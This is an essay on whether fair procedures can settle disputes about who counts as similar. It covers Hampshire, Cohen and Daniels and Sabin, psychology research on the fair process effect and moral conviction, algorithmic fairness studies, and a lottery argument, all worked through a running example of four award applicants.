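The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people almost everywhere have reason to favour fair procedures. In a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he argued that justice can't consist of harmony or consensus, because there will never be any, either in a city or in a single person's soul. He called fairness in procedures for resolving conflicts the fundamental kind of fairness, and thought that most cultures have recognised its value. The American political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1994), in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, quotes the central claim from Hampshire's review of a book by Rawls: "Outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be."

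On Cohen's reading, Hampshire starts from the great evils that people with very different moral outlooks agree on, which are murder, enslavement, starvation, torture and homelessness. These people can see that they need fair ways of negotiating to avoid such evils. No settlement will match everyone's idea of justice, so someone has to lose. It is therefore reasonable to demand a hearing, but fanatical to insist on winning as a general matter.

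Hampshire also appealed to what people do. According to The New York Review of Books, he held that even dictators have to listen to their generals and admirals to achieve their own ends. He saw the legal maxim *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side", as describing a universal feature of political life, because anyone who has to decide does better after comparing conflicting views.

This seems to be weaker support than Hampshire needed. A dictator listens to generals because they are useful and dangerous, but may never listen to a prisoner. The practice shows that rulers benefit from hearing some people, but a principle of fairness has to explain why they owe a hearing to people who can neither help nor hurt them. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* also argues that Hampshire failed to give the principle foundations that are both universal and morally compelling. His appeal to great evils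 is better, but it works best for conflicts that could end in violence. Ignoring C won't lead to violence over an award, so C needs some other reason to accept an unwelcome result from the committee.

Hampshire thought that some practices are always unjust, even if a society agrees to them. According to Cohen, he listed five: slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the absence of fair opportunities for women, and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes. People once took such practices to be natural and unchangeable. Hampshire thought that once people realise the practices could be otherwise, no good defence of them remains, and so no fair procedure could produce them. Cohen replies that this depends on what makes a procedure fair, which Hampshire never explained. If simple majority rule is enough to make a procedure fair, a majority with the wrong preferences could approve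 all five.

### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

The best-known practical version of the argument is "accountability for reasonableness", a health care framework developed by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. Health systems can't pay for every treatment, and they face a version of the dispute about B and C whenever they ration. Suppose that treating either of two patients costs the same and produces the same total benefit, but one of them is far sicker. Someone who thinks only benefit per pound matters will consider the patients alike, while someone who thinks the sickest should come first will not.

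Badano (2017) explains in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that Daniels drew attention to three conflicts of this sort. The first is how far to favour the sickest over producing more health in total. The second is when small benefits for many people outweigh a large benefit for a few. The third is whether everyone should have a fair chance of some benefit, even if the money would achieve more elsewhere. Daniels believed that justice requires health systems to protect people's opportunities, but he thought no available theory of opportunity was precise enough to settle these conflicts.

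Some countries first asked national commissions to state the principles that should govern rationing. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) cites an assessment that these principles were too general and unclear to use, and describes a second wave of reform that focused on fair processes. According to its subtitle, establishing a fair process is easier than agreeing on principles.

The framework sets four conditions, which Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, summarise as publicity, relevance, revisability and enforcement.

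- **Relevance.** Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting health needs. Fair-minded people, as *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains in its study of a Ugandan hospital, are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- **Publicity.** The decisions and the reasons for them must be open to everyone they affect.
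- **Appeals.** People must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-makers must be able to revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement.** Someone must make sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions, through either voluntary or public regulation.

These standards leave the procedure's exact form to each institution, so a hospital committee and a national agency could both meet them while working differently. Daniels and Sabin also hold that general requirements of justice limit which results are acceptable, so an agency can't defend a discriminatory decision by pointing out that it published its reasons and heard appeals.

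### The four conditions and the four applicants

The relevance condition would stop the awards committee from choosing A because A's parents gave money to the university, but it would not settle whether the committee should use the raw or the adjusted score. People who favour different scores can agree that performance and unequal schooling are both relevant and still disagree about which matters more.

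Publicity helps C challenge the decision, because the committee has to publish its reasons as well as its formula. If the committee says that the 10 points correct an error in the test, C can ask for evidence of the error. If it says that they make up for unfair funding, that evidence is irrelevant, but C can ask why one applicant should be disadvantaged to correct an injustice that C didn't cause.

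An appeal could correct a mistake in applying the rule, such as a clerk failing to add the points for B. It could also challenge the rule itself, for example with records of how earlier award-holders did at university. A successful challenge would help future applicants, but it may come too late for C, because B has probably spent the money by then.

Enforcement would give someone outside the committee, perhaps a university ombudsman, the power to check all this and order a new decision. Without it, the committee could publish its reasons and then ignore every challenge to them.

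After meeting all four conditions, the committee could still choose either A and B or A and C. Two universities with the same applicants could both follow the framework perfectly, yet only one might give C an award. That is awkward if fairness means treating like cases alike. It is much less awkward if the framework only makes decisions legitimate, because two bodies can each have the authority to decide, just as two towns can legitimately set different taxes.

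### Cohen on procedure and substance

Cohen doubts that disagreement gives procedures the special status that Hampshire claimed for them. He calls Hampshire's position "democratic pluralism" and divides it into three claims. The first is that modern democracies will always contain incompatible moral outlooks. The second is that people with those outlooks can still agree on fair democratic procedures. The third is that they can't be expected to agree on substantive questions of justice, such as how to distribute resources fairly. Cohen accepts the first claim but disputes the contrast between the other two.

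He argues that if moral disagreement leaves room for agreement on fair procedures, it also leaves room for agreement on substantive values. He supports this with three connections between democratic procedures and the values that supposedly lie outside them.

People need certain substantive guarantees before they can accept a procedure. Cohen imagines a society with several religions, where everyone agrees to settle disputes democratically and has full rights to vote and speak. The majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires worship on Sundays. Members of the minority can still campaign for its repeal, so their political rights are intact. But they believe their religion obliges them to worship on another day, and Cohen asks how they could have consented to a procedure that might realistically take this away. People are more likely to agree on the procedure if the constitution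 protects religious practice from the majority.

A democratic pluralist could reply that this society only needs a better procedure, such as one that requires a very large majority for laws about religion. But Cohen thinks that if the new procedure is fairer because it protects religious practice, people have to agree that religious practice deserves protection before they can agree on the procedure.

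Accepting a fair procedure also limits the arguments people can make within it. Someone who accepts that all adults should have access to political decisions can't consistently argue, when taking part in those decisions, that some citizens are worth less than others or that their interests count for less. Accepting the procedure therefore rules out some results. Cohen suggests that the habit of arguing within these limits may deepen agreement over time. European socialist parties, for example, set out to represent industrial workers, found that workers alone would not give them a majority, and came to address all citizens as equals.

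Finally, Cohen argues that it is reasonable to insist on being heard because people have strong convictions that give them reasons to speak, and because an equal right to take part is a public recognition of their equal worth. People's convictions also give them reasons to worship, write and make art, so the case for political speech extends to religious and artistic freedom. Likewise, recognising people as equals supports equal opportunity and a fair distribution of resources as well as an equal vote.

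Cohen's claim that people can agree on both procedure and substance or on neither is compatible with three different positions. A nihilist, in Cohen's loose use of the word, believes that moral disagreement prevents agreement on both. A communitarian worries that it does, and either concludes that people should seek a shared morality or denies that their disagreement is as deep as it looks. A democratic-egalitarian accepts that the disagreement is permanent but thinks that people can still agree on both. Cohen defends this last position, but his claim doesn't prove it, because it doesn't establish that people can agree on procedures.

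The nihilist would expect members of the awards committee to fight over the voting rule as bitterly as over the 10 points. The communitarian would tell them to work out together what the award is for. The democratic-egalitarian would point out that people who are willing to decide together as equals already have a lot in common, and that some answers are ruled out before the vote.

Cohen argues, by analogy with mathematics, that growing moral disagreement should reduce agreement on procedures and on substance together. As philosophers adopt stricter views about what counts as a proof, fewer theorems will be acceptable to everyone, but the remaining theorems will never all be about even numbers rather than odd ones.

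The comparison is persuasive about procedure and substance in general, but we can't infer much from it about particular questions. Almost everyone could accept the procedural rule "The committee should publish its reasons", while many people reject the substantive rule "B should get 10 extra points". The reverse also happens, since people argue fiercely about voting systems, while hardly anyone thinks that a public award should depend on an applicant's religion. Cohen accepts that people will sometimes tolerate a result they find deeply objectionable if they had a fair chance to make their case. Committee members can therefore agree to put the 10 points to a vote without agreeing about the points. But Cohen's argument undermines the idea that they can do this without relying on any shared view about how to treat people.

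### How the dispute returns inside the procedure

Suppose the committee lets a five-member panel vote on the 10 points, with each member representing either well-funded or poorly funded schools. Poorly funded schools teach four-fifths of the students in the area, but four-fifths of past winners came from well-funded ones. If the committee allocates seats by number of students, poorly funded schools get four seats and the adjusted score probably wins by four votes to one. If it allocates them by number of past winners, on the grounds that winners know most about the award, well-funded schools get four seats and the raw score probably wins by four votes to one. Both allocations give similar people an equal say, but they use different standards of similarity.

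The way the panel hears arguments raises the same problem. Even if each side gets an hour to speak, a well-funded school might send an experienced lawyer with a prepared report, while the other side sends a teacher who has had no time to prepare. Someone who thinks the award should take unequal funding into account will probably want the hearing to do so too, perhaps by paying for the teacher's research. An hour each may be enough for someone who thinks applicants should be judged as they are now. Cohen notes a similar range of views about political influence, from a guaranteed minimum for everyone, through a ban on inequalities that come from wealth, to strictly equal influence.

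The panel disagrees again when it asks which reasons are relevant, because the answer depends on the disputed purpose of the award. The injustice of school funding may be the most important reason if the purpose is to widen access, but irrelevant if the purpose is to predict performance and the injustice doesn't help with that. Whoever writes the statement of purpose therefore settles much of the dispute before the discussion begins.

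The panel could first vote on how to allocate the seats, but then someone would have to decide who votes in that earlier vote, and so on without end. According to this regress objection, nobody can ever start if every fair procedure must come from an earlier fair one. If the series does stop somewhere, it stops at a judgement about who should have a say, and people have to defend that judgement without appealing to an earlier procedure.

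After examining the theories of Hobbes and Rawls, Rosenfeld (1998) argues in *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* that a social contract theory is either purely procedural but not just, or just but procedural only in a derivative sense. The awards panel faces a similar choice. If the two kinds of school bargain with whatever power they have, the procedure may contain no contested view of fairness, but there is no reason to think that its result is just. If someone first corrects the imbalance of power, the result is more likely to be just, but much of that is due to the correction. Rosenfeld concludes that the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which bases law on open discussion, also fails to achieve purely procedural justice.

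One way to stop the regress is to start from procedures that are already established and familiar in a particular place. Philosophy Now's *Sir Stuart Hampshire* describes Hampshire's view that fair institutions respect such procedures. People then don't have to invent a starting point, and they may find the results easier to accept. But this does little to help B if the established procedure lets well-funded schools choose the panel.

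### Whether the four conditions are enough

Daniels claimed that his framework makes decisions fair as well as legitimate. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, doubts this because Daniels never makes clear which standard of fairness the decisions should meet. In Rid's view, the framework isn't a standard example of any classic type of procedural justice and is best described as "constrained pure procedural justice". Rid also thinks its four conditions need more detail and some amendment before they describe a fair process.

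The awards example illustrates what constrained pure procedural justice could mean. Both scores support an award for A and none for D, so a result that reversed those two would be unfair however the committee reached it. But a fair procedure might settle the choice between B and C, so that whichever of them it picks has won fairly. Limiting the procedure to that choice makes the claim of fairness much more plausible, though it still assumes that there is no right answer about B and C. Someone must also say where the limits are, and people may disagree about that too.

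Badano argues that the relevance condition allows so many criteria that it gives little guidance. His main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends whether Britain's National Health Service should pay for particular treatments. Daniels regarded NICE as a successful application of his ideas. NICE starts from cost-effectiveness, measured as the cost per additional year of life, adjusted for quality. When a treatment does badly on that measure, NICE may also consider how severe the disease is, whether patients are near the end of life, whether they are children or belong to a disadvantaged group, how innovative the treatment is, and how strongly stakeholders want it. All of these are somewhat relevant to value for money in meeting health needs, and the framework has no rule for weighing them against each other.

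Badano worries that decision-makers then have to weigh them by intuition, which they can't fully explain to others, so powerful interests and mere habit can influence the result without anyone noticing. He describes the pressure on local health authorities in England in 2005 to pay for the drug Herceptin for early-stage breast cancer. European regulators had not yet received the information they needed to assess its safety for that use. Newspapers and patient groups campaigned for the drug anyway, and the health secretary met staff from an authority that had refused to bypass the licensing process. The authority then reversed its decision.

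Badano concedes that publicity and appeals would help here, since no official would openly give political pressure as the reason. But an official who gave in to pressure could still publish a respectable list of criteria and report that, on balance, they favour the drug. A committee that promised to consider "performance and circumstances in the round" could do the same for a favoured applicant. This would be much harder if the committee had announced a 10-point adjustment in advance, because anybody could check the sum. Requiring decision-makers to publish their weights as well as their criteria, where they can, may therefore be a partial remedy.

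Badano suggests replacing relevance with a stricter condition, under which decision-makers would look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since some people must lose, they would compare the affected people in pairs, ask who has the stronger complaint, and choose the arrangement that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. This would also address his other objection to the framework, by limiting the sacrifices that cost-effectiveness can demand of a few people for small benefits to many. It works less well for B and C. C complains that an applicant with the same score won, and B would complain that the committee ignored the disadvantages B had overcome. To decide which complaint is stronger, the committee would have to decide how much schooling should count, which its members disagree about.

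There is also a case for loosening the relevance condition instead of tightening it. Committee members could offer reasons of any kind, including religious ones, and the others would judge each reason by its consistency and plausibility. The wider public would take part at every stage. Adopting this approach means admitting more openly that people will have to argue about who is similar, whatever procedure they use. But C might then lose for a reason that only members of one religion could accept, which the relevance condition was meant to prevent.

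### What agreement on procedure can still do

Defenders of the argument need only claim that people can often agree on a procedure more easily than on who is similar. That agreement may be partial, and people can revise it.

Partial agreement is enough to rule out many bad decisions. Supporters of the raw and adjusted scores can all reject secret criteria, bribes and decisions without appeal, even if they never agree on how to allocate the seats. Their reasons may differ, as long as they support the same rules. Partial agreement also weakens the regress objection. People don't need a prior procedure to establish that a committee should hear from those it affects if nobody involved denies it. The regress then stops at a substantive judgement, though one that people share.

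Agreement about substance can be partial in the same way. In *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage*, Norheim (2016) argues that criteria and a fair process are both important, in reply to those who want the process to replace all criteria. He lists three criteria that most ethicists accept for health care: cost-effectiveness, priority for the worse-off, and protection from ruinous costs. Most also reject treating people differently because of their race, gender, religion or social status, among other things, but whether age and responsibility for one's own illness should count remains contested. His lists are open to dispute, as he notes that Germany and the United States don't accept cost-effectiveness analysis. Still, they suggest that a health system could sensibly fix the criteria that people broadly share and use the procedure for the rest.

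People who lose a decision have another reason to accept it if it can be revised. C's supporters may accept the 10 points for three years if the committee promises to study the results and reconsider. Daniels emphasised this because he thought people often can't state good principles in advance and have to develop them through real cases. The argument is strongest where an institution makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Revision does little for a patient who dies before the appeal, and it helps no one if the people who benefit from the first decision also control the review.

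The evidence that it is easier to agree on procedures than on principles is weaker than the subtitle of Daniels's article suggests. The failure of the national commissions shows that general principles were hard to use, but not that people agreed on the processes that replaced them. Daniels also discusses a study of committees that decided on new technologies for cancer and heart disease. The members valued openness, and they improved some decisions by revising them. But he points out that these committees did not have to compare very different benefits for different groups of patients under a fixed budget, which is where disagreement about similarity is hardest. The make-up of the committees also mattered, since the one lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

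### An application to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applied the same argument to which values developers should build into AI systems when people disagree. He argued that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that developers should align AI systems with principles that come from fair processes. They criticise two common alternatives, that an AI system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither gives due weight to the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They expect principles from fair processes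 to be more complete and to vary appropriately with the context.

Developers may not have such a process yet. Schuster and Kilov agree that fair and generally accepted procedures could give people a political reason to accept an AI system's decisions, even decisions they think are morally wrong. They examine three existing methods: collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training systems on human ratings of their answers, and training them to follow a written set of principles. They conclude that none of the three gives people who reasonably disagree with a decision a good reason to accept it. Collecting judgements lets the public contribute, but Schuster and Kilov think this is not enough to make the resulting decisions legitimate.

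## Do people accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair?

The case for procedures depends partly on the prediction that when people disagree about who is similar, the losers will be more willing to live with the result if the procedure was fair. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, meaning that people generally accept an unfavourable outcome if it came from a fair procedure. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, describe a large body of research that found the effect, then report experiments in which it mostly disappeared.

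Some researchers ask people whether the procedure was fair, some ask whether the outcome was fair, and others ask whether people will accept the outcome. In the awards example, suppose the committee adds the 10 points and C loses to B. C could easily answer yes to the first question and no to the other two.

### Having a say in a dispute

Much of this research goes back to a 1975 book of laboratory experiments by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They compared two kinds of trial. In an adversary trial, each side has a lawyer who presents its evidence. In their "inquisitorial" trial, which was supposed to represent the courts of continental Europe, one neutral person gathers or presents the evidence for both sides.

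In their 1977 *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's work, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment about a made-up case of business espionage. The experimenters led some participants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each then went through one kind of trial and received a verdict. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial. In another experiment, students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it to three alternatives, although French and German courts don't use it. People who did not yet know which side of a dispute they would be on also preferred it. Thibaut and Walker based that last test on Rawls's proposal to judge principles of justice by what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.

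People can prefer a procedure without accepting its results, so a related experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, also looked at opinions of the verdict. The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they faced a charge of wrongdoing, though the students knew they were innocent. After an adversary or non-adversary trial, the researchers told them they had been found innocent or guilty. Those who had the adversary trial thought the verdict was fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased.

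Thibaut and Walker believed that people care about procedures mainly because procedures divide control between the disputants and the decision-maker. If so, people should want a hearing because it might change the decision. A 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the reason. Participants rated a procedure fairest when they could speak before the decision and least fair when they couldn't speak at all. Those who could speak only after the decision gave ratings in between, even though nothing they said could change it.

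Diamond and Zeisel had two main doubts about the 1975 book. Its participants were college students, who may be less willing than other adults to let a third party decide for them. Its version of the inquisitorial trial was also sometimes a parody, since in actual European courts lawyers for both sides suggest evidence and can question witnesses once the judge has finished. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people prefer having a lawyer on their side to having hardly any part in the trial, but weak evidence about smaller differences, such as whether C addresses the committee in person or only in writing.

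The experiments also tested only procedures for applying rules. Nobody asked the students to accept a law they thought was unjust, which is closer to what the committee would ask of C.

### How much a fair procedure does for the losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples of people reacting to decisions. They found that the fairness of the procedure was more strongly related to people's reactions when the outcome was unfair or unfavourable. This is encouraging for defenders of procedures, because the losers most need a reason to accept the result.

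In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) used field experiments and experiments with written scenarios to study how people react to policy decisions. They concluded that whether people accept a decision depends mostly on whether it favours them, and that democratic governments can achieve little by improving their procedures. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments with the general population that fit this conclusion. Respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who had wanted a different one.

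These findings may seem to conflict, but they can all be true. Suppose that people rate how acceptable a decision is from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 9 | 8 |
| Losers | 5 | 2 |

The fair procedure adds 3 points for losers and only 1 for winners, the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe. Losers are still 4 points below winners when the procedure is fair and 6 below when it is unfair, so the outcome matters more than the procedure in every comparison. If the awards committee worked like this, it would be well worth giving C a fair hearing, but C would still be much less happy with the decision than B.

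Findings may also depend on whether researchers study the procedure itself or people's opinion of it. Esaiasson and colleagues agree that people value procedures they perceive as fair. But a government can change only the procedure, not people's opinion of it, and people may not notice an improvement or agree that it is one. People who dislike a result may also think worse of the procedure afterwards. In that case, a survey would find that people who think the procedure was fair also accept the result, even if improving the procedure would persuade nobody.

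Political scientists call the willingness to accept an unwelcome decision "losers' consent". Remcho notes in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* that research has mostly studied it in elections. Acceptance is easier there because the losers can usually try again in a few years, while C may only apply for the award once. Trust in the wider system is a separate question, which Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2024) examine in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*. C might still trust the university in general while rejecting this decision.

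### When people don't know what others received

*How do I judge my outcome when I do not know* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) explored one explanation for why the procedure affects what people think of the outcome. Under this explanation, people normally judge their own share by comparing it with what others received, but if they don't know what others received, they judge it by the procedure instead. According to Skitka and Houston's summary of the research, people use the procedure this way only when they can't make that comparison.

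Suppose C gets a letter saying only that the application failed. If the committee seemed careful, C might assume it probably chose the right people. If the letter adds that B won with the same raw score, C can judge the result more directly and has less need to consider how careful the committee was.

Lacking a shared standard of similarity is in one respect like not knowing who won. Even after learning that B won, C can't judge whether the result is fair without knowing whether B is relevantly like C. An applicant who can't decide whether the 10 points belong in the score is therefore in much the same position as someone who hasn't heard who won, and it would be natural for that applicant to rely on the procedure.

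But most people in the dispute are not in that position, because each side confidently uses its own standard, even though the two sides don't share one. In the psychologists' explanation, people lack a fact about someone else's outcome, which the experimenter can easily provide. In the awards dispute, everyone may already know all the scores, all the schools and both winners. We should therefore expect a fair procedure to do more to help people accept the result if they are undecided about the 10 points than if they have made up their minds.

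Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition might therefore make C less willing to accept the result. If C can look up B's score, C no longer needs to judge the result by the procedure. That would still be a poor argument for secrecy, since if C accepts the result only because nobody mentioned B, C would have good reason to feel cheated on finding out.

### When people are sure of the right answer

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have studied people who are confident about what the result should be. They define a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as reflecting their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people how much their view on an issue reflects those beliefs, so two people with the same view can hold it with different degrees of moral conviction.

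Skitka and Houston first asked 61 students about criminal trials. The students agreed strongly, averaging above 7 out of 9, with every statement that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. They were neutral, averaging 5.08, about tolerating the release of some guilty people whose guilt nobody could prove.

Another 136 students then read one of 12 versions of a newspaper story about the murder of a young couple. The versions differed in three ways:

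- **Guilt.** Readers learned that the defendant had bragged about the crime, that a friend of his had bragged about it, or that people who knew the case were deeply divided.
- **Procedure.** The detective either told the truth when he applied for a search warrant or lied to get it. When he told the truth, the judge later excluded the evidence anyway because the warrant should not have been granted. When he lied, the judge didn't know and allowed the evidence.
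- **Verdict.** The jury either convicted or acquitted the defendant.

How fair readers thought the outcome was depended much more on whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt, which explained 41% of the variation in ratings, than on the procedure, which explained 3%. When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, the detective's honesty did not significantly affect their ratings. When guilt was unclear, the verdict had no significant effect, but the average rating was 1.04 after the proper procedure and −0.41 after the improper one, on a scale from −4 to +4. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

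Skitka and Houston tested a more extreme violation in a second experiment, since a lie about an informer may seem minor next to the conviction of an innocent person. The 123 students read that the defendant either received a proper trial and a death sentence, or was shot dead by a victim's father on the way into court. Whether readers knew that he was guilty or knew that he was innocent, they did not rate his death as significantly fairer after a trial than after the shooting. The trial made a significant difference only when his guilt was unclear, with an average fairness rating of 0.35 after the trial and −1.29 after the shooting.

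These experiments were small. The first had about 11 readers for each version of the story, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of procedure. All the readers were students, and they judged the case as outsiders. In the earlier experiment with 111 undergraduates, the students also knew the right verdict, because they knew they were innocent, but the type of trial still affected their opinion of it. Perhaps procedures matter more to people when the case is their own, or when the procedure gives them an advocate instead of only restraining the police.

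Skitka and Houston also found that readers thought worse of the procedure when it led to the wrong verdict, even if the police and the court had behaved properly. *When do fair procedures not matter* (2009) reports a similar reaction in two studies of 108 and 277 people. When an outcome violated a central part of people's identity, giving them a say did not improve their opinion of the procedure or the outcome. They tended to doubt that anyone had considered their views before deciding. The awards committee therefore can't count on people to keep approving of its procedure once they know the result. Supporters of the raw score might agree to a vote in advance and then, after losing it, conclude that the chair never listened to them.

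### Evidence from real disputes

Skitka and Houston describe a national survey about Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose father in Cuba and relatives in Miami fought over his custody in 2000. The researchers questioned people several weeks before federal officials seized the boy by force, just after the raid, and again when he returned to Cuba. How strongly people felt that one result was morally required best predicted whether they later thought the procedure and the outcome were fair. Adding their views from before the raid on how fair the procedure was did not significantly improve the prediction.

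Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, review later work with similar results. One study looked at reactions to a 2006 US Supreme Court decision that let states decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they thought the decision was fair and whether they accepted it than their earlier view of the Court's legitimacy was. Researchers replicated the finding when the Court ruled that laws against same-sex marriage were unconstitutional.

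These surveys can't rule out every other difference between people with strong and weak convictions, but there are also experiments. In the one most like the dispute over the awards, a group had to decide how to divide a donation to a charity whose aims agreed or conflicted with each participant's view on abortion. Only some participants had a say. People thought it was fairer to have a say, but having one did not change how fair they thought the choice of charity was. For those with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected whether they thought the decision was fair. Participants could approve of being heard and still reject the result, although the case for procedures tends to join the two.

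Convictions can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment in the review, researchers told people about a legal decision, gave them a questionnaire and a pen, and asked for both back. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions than if it had agreed with them.

In 2008, Napier and Tyler questioned whether moral convictions override procedural fairness. Defenders of the original analysis replied that people's earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict their later views of it, even when they have strong convictions, but have little or no effect on whether they accept the decision.

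Moral conviction may matter so much because it tends to come with a belief that there is a right answer. Across 21 issues, Skitka and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 between how strongly people held a view as a moral conviction and how objectively true they thought it was. Someone with a strong moral conviction will therefore usually deny that the award is a case of pure procedural justice, and see it as more like a trial, with a correct outcome that the committee might get wrong.

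This suggests that some of the committee's disagreements about similarity will be harder to settle by procedure than others. The member who wants the 10 points because the test is inaccurate may accept a vote while waiting for better data, but the member who wants them because the funding was unfair is more likely to hold that view as a moral conviction. This is an inference from the studies above, which concern murder, abortion and disputed court rulings. People may care much less about how a university scores applications, and the committee could ask them whether they do.

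### When an algorithm makes the decision

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 early studies of whether people think algorithmic decisions are fair. The studies contained over 25,000 observations, but 23 of the studies took place in the United States and almost all the evidence came from Western democracies. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only which facts about people a system uses, while social scientists usually included consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed, among other things. A finding that procedural fairness matters to people could therefore mean very different things in two of these studies.

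Outcomes also affect people's opinions of algorithms. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, cite research in which people's views of an algorithm's fairness depended heavily on whether it had given them a good outcome. Esch, Fares and colleagues tested this with 329 people who received topics for a university course. The allocation process was the same for everyone, but some participants believed a lecturer had made the decision and others believed an AI system had. Participants gave better evaluations when the result was more favourable to them. However, the stakes were low, and people might think harder about the process if they were refused a loan.

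Researchers can ask people to help choose a system's criteria rather than judge a finished system. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, did this with 26 people who had no expertise in AI, using a credit-rating system and a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. In individual sessions, each participant chose which of 20 recorded features, such as age or gender, mattered for fairness, and ranked them. They then chose a fairness measure for each feature and decided how much inequality was acceptable, thinking aloud as they worked.

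The participants wanted to check for unfairness on many features that the law does not protect. They chose different measures for different features, whereas experts often apply one measure to everything. Some participants preferred to design their own measures. Experts commonly accept a system if one group's rate of favourable decisions is at least 80% of another's, or if the gap is no more than 10 percentage points. The participants' limits varied widely but were generally stricter.

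Nobody in this study was refused credit, so it doesn't show whether people accept a refusal more readily when they helped choose the criteria. It does suggest that asking people for their criteria will reveal more disagreement about similarity, at least at first. A bank that consulted these 26 people would have to combine their preferences into one system, and most of the people would see that it wasn't the system they had asked for. Having had a say might lead them to accept it, but knowing exactly which of their preferences were left out might make them resent it. Researchers could test this by letting one group help choose the criteria, giving another group criteria chosen by experts, and comparing how people in each group react to being refused.

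### Accepting a result and its being fair

All these experiments measure what people think is fair or are willing to accept, and both can be mistaken. In the experiment with 111 undergraduates, the adversary trial made verdicts seem more accurate, but every guilty verdict was wrong because every participant was innocent. The readers who thought a guilty man's death was about as fair after a shooting as after a trial did not show that the shooting was fair.

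*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) calls people's concern for fair procedures a "double-edged sword" because it can leave them open to manipulation. Suppose the committee secretly chooses A and B on Monday and invites C to speak on Tuesday. Going by the 1990 experiment on voice, C would probably think better of this procedure than of one without a hearing, even if C knew the decision had already been made. The hearing would make the committee look better without giving C any influence over the award.

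People can also reject a legitimate decision. The evidence on moral conviction therefore weakens the argument that fair procedures keep the peace more than it weakens the argument that the committee owes C a hearing even if the hearing doesn't change C's mind.

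## When is a lottery the fair answer?

If neither side will accept the other's measure of similarity, the committee could try to satisfy both. Under the formula for individual fairness, two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues wrote the formula for one metric, but a committee can apply it twice, with the raw metric and with the adjusted one. For the four applicants, only an equal lottery meets both requirements. This result takes a few lines to work out and is not one of Dwork and colleagues' theorems.

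### Satisfying both yardsticks at once

If a rule satisfies both metrics, the gap between two applicants' chances can't exceed the smaller of their two distances. A and B are at distance 0 on the adjusted metric, B and C on the raw metric, and C and D on the adjusted metric, so each pair must have equal chances. All four therefore have the same chance, and with two awards to give, that chance is ½. This holds however many points count as a complete difference, because a gap of 0 points is always a distance of 0.

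A and D are 1 apart on both metrics, so if they were the only applicants, the committee could give A an award and D nothing. When B and C also apply, the chain through them rules this out. In general, the gap between two people's chances can't exceed the total distance along any chain of people that connects them, using whichever metric puts each neighbouring pair closer together. If every link is 0, the people at the two ends must have equal chances, even if everybody thinks they are completely different. Adding a third metric could tighten these limits but never loosen them.

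Near-ties have almost the same effect as the exact ties in the example. Suppose B had scored 72, and 20 points counted as a complete difference on both scores. A and B would be 0.1 apart on the adjusted metric, B and C would be 0.1 apart on the raw metric, and C and D would be 0 apart on the adjusted metric, so A's chance could be at most 0.2 (20 percentage points) higher than D's. A committee that wanted the highest raw scores would give A, B, C and D chances of 62.5%, 52.5%, 42.5% and 42.5%, which is still close to an equal lottery.

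Equal chances don't guarantee equal results for the two kinds of school. An equal draw has six equally likely pairs of winners. Four of them include one applicant from each kind of school, so each kind gets one award with probability ⅔, and otherwise one kind gets both. The committee could prevent this by drawing one award between A and C and the other between B and D. Each applicant would still have a ½ chance. Both draws satisfy the formula, because it limits only individual chances.

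### Why a chance might count for something

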